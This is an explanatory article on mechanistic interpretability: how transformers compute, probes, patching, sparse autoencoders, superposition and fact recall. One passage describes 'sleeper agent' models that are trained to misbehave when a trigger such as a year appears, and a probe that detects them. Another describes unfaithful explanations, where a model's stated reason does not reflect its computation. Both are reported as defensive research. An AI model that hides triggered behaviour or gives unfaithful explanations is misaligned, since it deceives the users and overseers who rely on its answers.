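# How large language models represent knowledge, and how their reasoning can fail unseen

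## What happens inside a language model, and how can researchers look?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It produces answers by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Developers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but they do not design the methods it uses to compute answers, which develop during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those methods are. This matters partly because a model can reach a right answer by a bad method, and the answer alone does not show which method it used.

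Researchers do most of the detailed work on open models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. A fault found in one of these models may not exist in others, including the strongest models of late 2026.

### One prompt, from tokens to scores

A competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The model is a transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models.

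The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in where they cut. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside models. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

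That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer updates the vector h in two moves:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes there persists unless a later layer deletes it by adding the negative of what was written.

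Attention heads move information between positions. At the last token, "of", a head computes a query vector q. It also computes a key vector k and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product q · k for each key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in q, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "of". Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the tokens of "Colosseum" can affect what happens at "of", but not the reverse.

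MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately. The usual form is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to about four times as many numbers, called neurons. The nonlinear function σ then transforms these numbers, in the simplest version by setting every negative one to zero, and W₂ returns the result to the original size. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention routes and combines information.

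After the last layer, an unembedding matrix U turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if "Rome" scores 3 points above "Paris", it is e³, or about 20, times as probable. The model computes such a prediction at every position of the prompt, but only the one at "of", the last position, is used to continue the text. The software appends the chosen token and runs the model again for the next one. Everything needed to produce "Rome" therefore has to reach the stream at "of" by the last layer, which is why researchers so often study the last position in their experiments.

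### Weights and activations

The prompt does not mention Rome, so the link between the Colosseum and Rome has to come from the weights, also called parameters, which are the entries of the matrices above. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, the weights start out random, the model predicts the next word trillions of times, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer and position while it processes a text, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

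"The model knows that the Colosseum is in Rome" can mean either that the weights would produce "Rome" for some suitable prompt or that the activation at some layer and position currently represents Rome. Either can be true without the other. The weights may store a fact that the activations never represent, even on a prompt whose answer depends on it. And if a story begins by moving the Colosseum to Paris, the activations may represent Paris as its location even though the weights store Rome.

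Researchers can record and alter both weights and activations. Editing the weights changes the model's behaviour on every later prompt that depends on the edited weights, whereas editing an activation affects only one run. Activation edits are therefore better for finding out what a given computation depends on.

### What can be read?

A linear probe tests whether an activation contains information about some property. The researcher collects activations from many labelled texts, for instance sentences about landmarks in Rome and in Paris, and trains a simple classifier on them:

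prediction = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation, training on the labelled examples sets W and b, and g turns the result into a class or a number. If the probe does well on new examples, the property can be read out linearly at that layer. A flexible enough classifier can also do well because of its own capacity to fit patterns, so researchers train it on randomly assigned labels too and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. Barez and colleagues call the difference selectivity. When it is low, the probe's accuracy may come from that capacity.

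The logit lens needs no training. It applies the matrix U, which normally acts only on the last layer's vector, to the vector from an earlier layer. The output is a ranked list of tokens, which is roughly the prediction the model would make if its layers stopped there. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy graduate students, one student gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Tokens for "steward" ranked high in the middle layers, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

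The lens assumes that early layers encode information the same way as the last layer, but often they don't. Rai, Zhou and colleagues report in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) that in BLOOM, another open model, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often the input token. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found nothing interpretable before layer 21 on a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B. To fix this, they developed the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. Because it is trained to match the model's final output, it can miss intermediate steps that the final output does not contain.

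Reading a model's activations is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. The probe uses little more than the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input had a more than 99% chance of ranking above a random untriggered one. Such a monitor can work without explaining why the model misbehaves. Showing how a model reached its answer takes more than reading activations, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

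### What is used?

Researchers can find out what a model uses by changing something inside it and observing the effect on its output. One method, ablation, removes a component or a direction. The crudest version sets the component's activation to zero, but the component may never produce that value in normal operation, so the model may fail merely because the value is unusual. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts is less disruptive, but the average can also be a value that never occurs normally. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre, where no real activation falls.

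Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure on the Colosseum. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved one. Record how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for each layer. Written out, with M for the Rome logit minus the Paris logit,

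effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

The experiment can only trace information that differs between the two prompts, so its findings depend on the choice of the second prompt. A patch from the Louvre prompt traces the identity of the landmark. A patch from the same sentence in Italian traces the language, and a patch from "The Colosseum is in the country of" traces the requested attribute.

The direction of patching also matters. Copying a normal activation into a disrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a disrupted activation into a normal run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logical cases to show that these tests can give different answers. If an output needs both A and B, disrupting either one breaks it, so each looks necessary, but restoring only one does not bring the output back. If either A or B is enough,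 disrupting one changes nothing because the other still produces the output, and a careless experimenter would conclude that neither matters. Real models do contain backup components of this kind. Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between two sites, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for some idealised cases.

Reading activations and patching them work well together, because the top token in a readout can be merely related to the information that affects the model's answer. In a demonstration on an open-weight model, Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 20 to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. It ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third. Yet patching that same activation into the Colosseum prompt changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

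### A toy model with two directions

A made-up example shows why researchers need separate tests for whether information can be read from an activation and whether the model uses it. Suppose the activation at the last position has two numbers, (a, b). The number a is +1 if the landmark in the prompt is in Rome and −1 if it is in Paris, while b is +1 if the landmark's name looks Italian or Latin and −1 if it does not. The final step computes the Rome-minus-Paris score as 3b and ignores a.

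| Landmark | (a, b) | Probe on a | Score, 3b | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum (Rome) | (+1, +1) | Rome | +3 | Rome |
| Louvre (Paris) | (−1, −1) | Paris | −3 | Paris |
| Keats–Shelley House (Rome) | (+1, −1) | Rome | −3 | Paris |
| Medici Fountain (Paris) | (−1, +1) | Paris | +3 | Rome |

A linear probe with weights w = (1, 0) finds the right city every time. The model gets two out of four.

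One way to test whether the probe's direction matters is amnesic probing, which deletes it from the activation and checks the output:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

For the Colosseum, this turns (+1, +1) into (0, +1), and the score stays at +3. Patching gives a consistent result. Copying only a from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run also leaves the score at +3, whereas copying only b lowers it to −3, an effect of 6, and changes the answer to "Paris".

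If a researcher copies the whole activation, as many patching experiments do, the answer again becomes "Paris". A researcher who ran only the probe and this whole-vector patch would correctly find that the activation contains the correct city and that it determines the answer. They could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model uses the correct city to produce its answer.

The choice of examples could also hide the problem. On famous landmarks like the Colosseum and the Louvre, a and b always agree, so neither the model's accuracy nor the probe's can be used to tell them apart. That requires an example on which they differ, such as the Keats–Shelley House. Amnesic probing is also less conclusive in real models than in the toy, because a real model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If deleting a direction leaves the output unchanged, that doesn't prove the model wasn't using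 it.

### Which subspace carries a variable?

In the toy, each property has a coordinate to itself. In a real network a property more often lies along a slanted direction that mixes many coordinates, and patching individual neurons then gives misleading answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, work through the smallest possible case. Their network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

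h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive value means "true". The network gets all four cases right, though narrowly, since the output for (1, 1) is only 0.08.

If neuron h₁ carries x₁, then running the network on (0, 1) but replacing h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1) should make the network behave as though both inputs were 1, and output "true". The swap raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the output is −0.26, which means "false". The hypothesis is therefore wrong, even though the network makes no mistakes on its task. Rotating the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. The same swap along the rotated x₁ axis gives 0.08, which correctly means "true". The network does keep the two inputs separate, but each is stored across both neurons.

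Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such rotations automatically. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables. DAS then learns a rotation of the activation by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. It adjusts the rotation until swapping a chosen group of rotated coordinates between runs has, as nearly as possible, the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. Researchers measure success by the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

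Researchers can misinterpret a subspace even when it scores perfectly on swap tests. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved in every swap like the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words, with no separate record of the relation between them. In a small network for comparing pairs of items, however, they found a relation ("these two are equal") that did not break down into the items themselves.

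### Which features act on which?

Probes and DAS both start with a concept that researchers already have in mind. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) contrast this with reverse engineering, in which researchers first divide the network into parts and then ask what each part does. Neurons are the obvious parts to study, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks may also store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

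A sparse autoencoder looks for better pieces. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder E turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An activation of 4,000 numbers with an eightfold expansion gives 32,000 candidate features, and one common variant allows between 32 and 150 of them to be active at a time. To describe what a feature stands for, people or other language models look through the texts on which it is most active. The description is a hypothesis, and researchers have to intervene on the feature to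 show that it has any effect.

An attribution graph maps how such features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced the method on an 18-layer language model. The researchers train a stand-in for the model's MLP layers, built from sparse features. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For every pair of active features, they then calculate a direct influence, which is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by how strongly its output pushes on the later feature's input after passing through the stream and the attention heads. On the Colosseum prompt, such a graph might show a feature for the landmark feeding a feature for Rome, which raises the score of the token "Rome".

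The calculation holds the attention weights fixed at the values they took on that prompt. A graph can therefore show that information moved from "Colosseum" to "of" without showing why the head attended to that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover why heads attend where they do. The stand-in also only approximates the MLP layers it replaces. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for popular open-weight models, says the graphs "partially" reveal a model's steps.

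### Hidden faults

A hidden fault is a flaw in the internal computation that is not visible in the answer. Hidden faults take three forms, and the toy model has all of them.

A model can reach a right answer through a computation that fails on similar inputs. The toy model places the Colosseum in Rome because the name looks Latin, and the same rule also places the Medici Fountain there, though it is in Paris. Sharkey and colleagues mention a real case in which image recognition models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Testing on more photos of fishermen holding fish will not reveal this shortcut. Researchers can reveal it with inputs that contain either the shortcut or the real property but not both, or with a patch that changes one and leaves the other alone.

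A correct intermediate result can also get lost before the output. In the toy model, the activation for the Keats–Shelley House contains the right city, but the model still answers "Paris". To a reader this looks like ignorance, although the network had the right result and failed to use it. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers of a real transformer may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. A readout at layer 10 is only partial evidence of such a loss, because a probe can pick up information that was never in a form the later layers could use. The evidence is much stronger if patching the early result into a later layer restores the right answer.

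A model's explanation can also fail to match its computation. Suppose the toy model could write, and a user asked why it placed the Colosseum in Rome. It might reply that the Colosseum stands next to the Roman Forum, which is true, relevant and convincing. But b produced the answer, and b depends only on what the name looks like. Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, so this one is unfaithful even though it is true. A researcher could show this by changing b, but not by checking the explanation's facts. If the answer changes to "Paris" while the Colosseum is still next to the Forum, the Forum was not the reason for the original answer.

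## What form does a concept take in the activations?

The toy model had one coordinate for the landmark's city and another for the look of its name. A real activation has a few thousand coordinates, and a language model deals with far more concepts than that, so most concepts can't have a coordinate to themselves. Most researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a weighted sum of directions,

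h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

where each v is a fixed direction for one feature, such as "this text is a question", and each z is how strongly that feature is present in the text at hand.

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than transformers. In 2013 researchers noticed that in word vectors from an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues warn that how often such patterns hold depends on the test. One set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one.

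### Reading, adding and removing a direction

If a concept is a direction, researchers should be able to read it, add it and remove it. They have done all three in language models.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged its activations over them. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all emotions, then removed directions along which activations vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. The dot product of a new activation with the resulting vector measures how strongly the emotion is present. The measurements seem to follow meaning and not just wording. In the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", they changed with the dose, even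 though the rest of the text stayed almost the same.

Adding a direction to activations is known as steering. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) gives a typical formula:

h′ = h ± η‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The number η sets the size of the push relative to the activation's length, in that case between 1% and 5%. Sofroniew and colleagues used a larger push, half the average length of the activations. They asked Claude to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that starts level with another and gains 212 points would be chosen over it about 77% of the time.

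The evidence from removal is strongest for sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing a single direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying the sentences of a standard sentiment test set. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction only at commas, where the network had stored a summary of the sentiment so far. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), deleting a pleasant–unpleasant direction from three models lowered accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by at most 0.88. But this was the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the activations, so the result shows that the direction contains sentiment information, not whether the models use it.

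These successes support a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are directions, rather than the strong version, in which all of them are. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and that a testable claim has to specify the model, layer, feature and data. The choice of feature mattered in a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

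*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the directions that represent concepts can change between layers or languages and are rarely exactly perpendicular to one another, though they often work well enough for steering.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The number of features, m, can exceed the number of entries in the activation, d. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) studies it in networks small enough to understand fully.

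Take three features in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these directions have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero, as the simplest MLP nonlinearity does.

| Features present | Activation | Raw readings of 1, 2, 3 | After zeroing negatives |
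|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, all the interference is negative and the nonlinearity removes it. When two are present, only those two features appear, at half strength. When three are present, they cancel out completely.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each of the three features is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide in about 3 texts in 10,000. A network that gave its two dimensions to two features and dropped the third would fail whenever the third appeared, in 1 text in 100, which is over thirty times as often. If each feature were present in half of all texts, the two schemes would fail equally often. Most features of language are presumably closer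 to the first case, since most specific topics, such as the Colosseum, appear in few texts.

High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than two dimensions do. A random direction can be built by setting each of its d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d by coin toss. The dot product of two such directions, which measures their overlap, is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d. These terms mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. The chance of an overlap above ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), which shrinks exponentially as d grows. Adding up that chance over all pairs shows that roughly e^(dε²/4) directions fit with no overlap above ε. At d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and about 10 billion for ε = 0.15.

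Small overlaps can still add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the reading of feature i as

ẑᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

where aⱼ is the direction along which the network writes feature j and bᵢ is the probe for feature i. Every term with j ≠ i is interference. If k features are present at once, each overlap has to stay below about ε/k to guarantee a total error below ε. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that no arrangement does much better. Squaring the number of stored features therefore only doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples them. Nonlinear methods of reading could make do with about k log(m/k). But a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in a single step only if the feature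 is linearly readable.

Garg and colleagues also show that the direction for writing a feature can differ from the direction for reading it. A good probe can therefore be a poor steering vector, even when the hypothesis holds exactly. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with the "happy" direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The matching probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). Steering with the "cat" probe would raise the "cat" reading by 1.56 but also lower the "happy" reading by 0.94.

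### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the small separate network that rebuilds activations from a long and mostly empty list, tries to recover them. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Researchers start from random weights and adjust them, one batch of activations at a time, to lower the loss, which is the squared rebuilding error plus λ times the total size of the entries in z. The language model itself does not change. The columns of W_dec are the candidate feature directions. Researchers usually hold them to a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking the entries of z and stretching the columns to match. The natural quantity to penalise would be the number of nonzero entries,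 but a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the sum of sizes stands in for it.

The three-feature example shows why the penalty favours the correct directions. A dictionary of v₁, v₂ and v₃ rebuilds the activation v₂ perfectly with a single entry of 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary of left, right, up and down also rebuilds it perfectly, but uses 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a larger penalty of 1.37λ. This result depends on the features usually appearing separately. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, one entry for their sum would incur a smaller penalty than two separate entries, and the autoencoder would tend to merge them.

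Many of the directions are recognisable. Lee and colleagues list features for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M, and for security vulnerabilities, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude write more about the bridge. However, the rebuilt activations are never exact, and researchers disagree about how far to trust the dictionaries.

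### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cited a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition could explain such "polysemantic" neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found many features sharing neurons in early layers, but neurons that seemed dedicated to single features in middle layers. In 2026, several groups re-examined individual neurons and found them much easier to interpret than previously thought.

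In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 at each token position, reproduced nearly the whole gap. Setting only those 200 to their averages nearly eliminated it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers used the MLP layer's output, after the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from individual neurons.

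That result shows how few neurons a task depends on, but any of those 200 neurons could still do something unrelated in other texts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain because it depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came, over training, to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", and whether that counts as one job is partly subjective.

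The essay's argument against superposition as the cause of hard-to-interpret neurons comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the mixing, the new version should have mixed concepts too. Smaller versions also kept unrelated concepts separate, but their neurons were coarser. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for different kinds.

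A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also generated written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They note that some neurons are polysemantic.

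The 92.2% is easy to over-interpret, because a larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons and still use more of them on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That growth makes it harder to follow a whole computation by reading neuron descriptions.

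In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method that identifies the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it fires both on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, but it adds "John" in both cases.

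So the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs is compatible with the newer one that they rarely write unrelated things together. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that single neurons carry usable information, but not all of it.

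These results conflict with one claim about superposition, that networks fold unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they run out of neurons. Cammarata's figures, if they hold up, make that a minor effect in modern language models. The results are still compatible with overlapping directions in the residual stream, and clean neurons may even require them. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each writing its own vector into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' directions have to overlap unless the neurons write very few distinct things.

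### Concepts that need more than one direction

A direction carries one number, the amount of some feature, and not every concept fits on a single scale. If the days of the week lay along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are consecutive days. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in one circle and the months in another. GPT-2 also arranges the years of the twentieth century in a circle.

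A circle takes up two dimensions, so it could be just two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that are statistically independent or that form a mixture. Independent parts satisfy p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude roughly do. In a mixture, the pieces never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

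On an ideal circle, day n sits at (cos 2πn/7, sin 2πn/7), with Monday as day 0. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle does not make them so. Real activations are noisier, and Engels and colleagues measure separability and mixture by degree. Their separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around one line. GPT-2's weekdays scored 0.95 bits on the separability index and 0.475 on the mixture index, which makes them harder to split by both measures than a typical group of features.

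Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary entries could span a circle's plane, but rebuilding a point on the circle would then usually require both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. So the autoencoder tends to learn many entries that point in similar directions around the circle. They grouped GPT-2's dictionary entries by similarity into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the results. The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

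To test whether models use the circle, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this edit shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, with clearer results for weekdays than for months. Points between the days also have meaning on Mistral's circle, where "very early on Monday" lands on the Sunday side of Monday. GPT-2 has the weekday circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

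The circles show that not every feature is a single direction. The weighted sum at the start of the section still holds almost entirely, because a circle lies in a plane and the plane's contribution still adds to everything else in the activation. A July 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that this additive property is what matters, and that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions. Lee and colleagues report a more serious exception, which is that GRUs, a type of recurrent network older than the transformer, can store a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. It is unclear how common circles and other shapes are in language models. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare, have more than the two dimensions they tested, or were missed by their clustering.

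## Where are facts stored, and how is one recalled?

A competent model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The link between Jordan and basketball has to come from the weights, as with the Colosseum and Rome. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) recount in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that most work on recall describes three steps between the weights and the answer.

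"Jordan" alone could mean a country, a river or any number of people. In the early layers, attention heads at "Jordan" bring in information from "Michael", so the activation there comes to represent the full name. MLP layers at the same position then add attributes of the player, such as basketball and Chicago. Meanwhile, the last position, "of", takes in information from the words "plays the sport of" about which kind of attribute is needed. Attention heads at "of" then extract the matching attribute, basketball, from the activation at "Jordan".

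Later words can't affect the computation at "Jordan", so it is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the player's sport, team or birthplace. It therefore makes sense for the MLP layers to add many attributes there and for a later position to select one.

### MLP layers as memories

Written neuron by neuron, the first section's formula for an MLP layer becomes

MLP(h) = σ(k₁ · h + c₁) v₁ + σ(k₂ · h + c₂) v₂ + … + b

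Here kᵢ is a row of the first matrix, vᵢ is a column of the second, and cᵢ and b are biases. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream.

A made-up neuron shows how a layer could recall a fact. Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael and j be 1 if the surname is Jordan, and let the neuron's activation be ReLU(m + j − 1). The activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Jackson or Barbara Jordan. If the neuron's value vector combines the directions for basketball and Chicago, the layer adds both whenever the full name appears. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the same player to distinguish combining features (two names into one person) from recalling facts (from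 the person to the sport). This neuron does both at once. Real models usually spread such work over many neurons.

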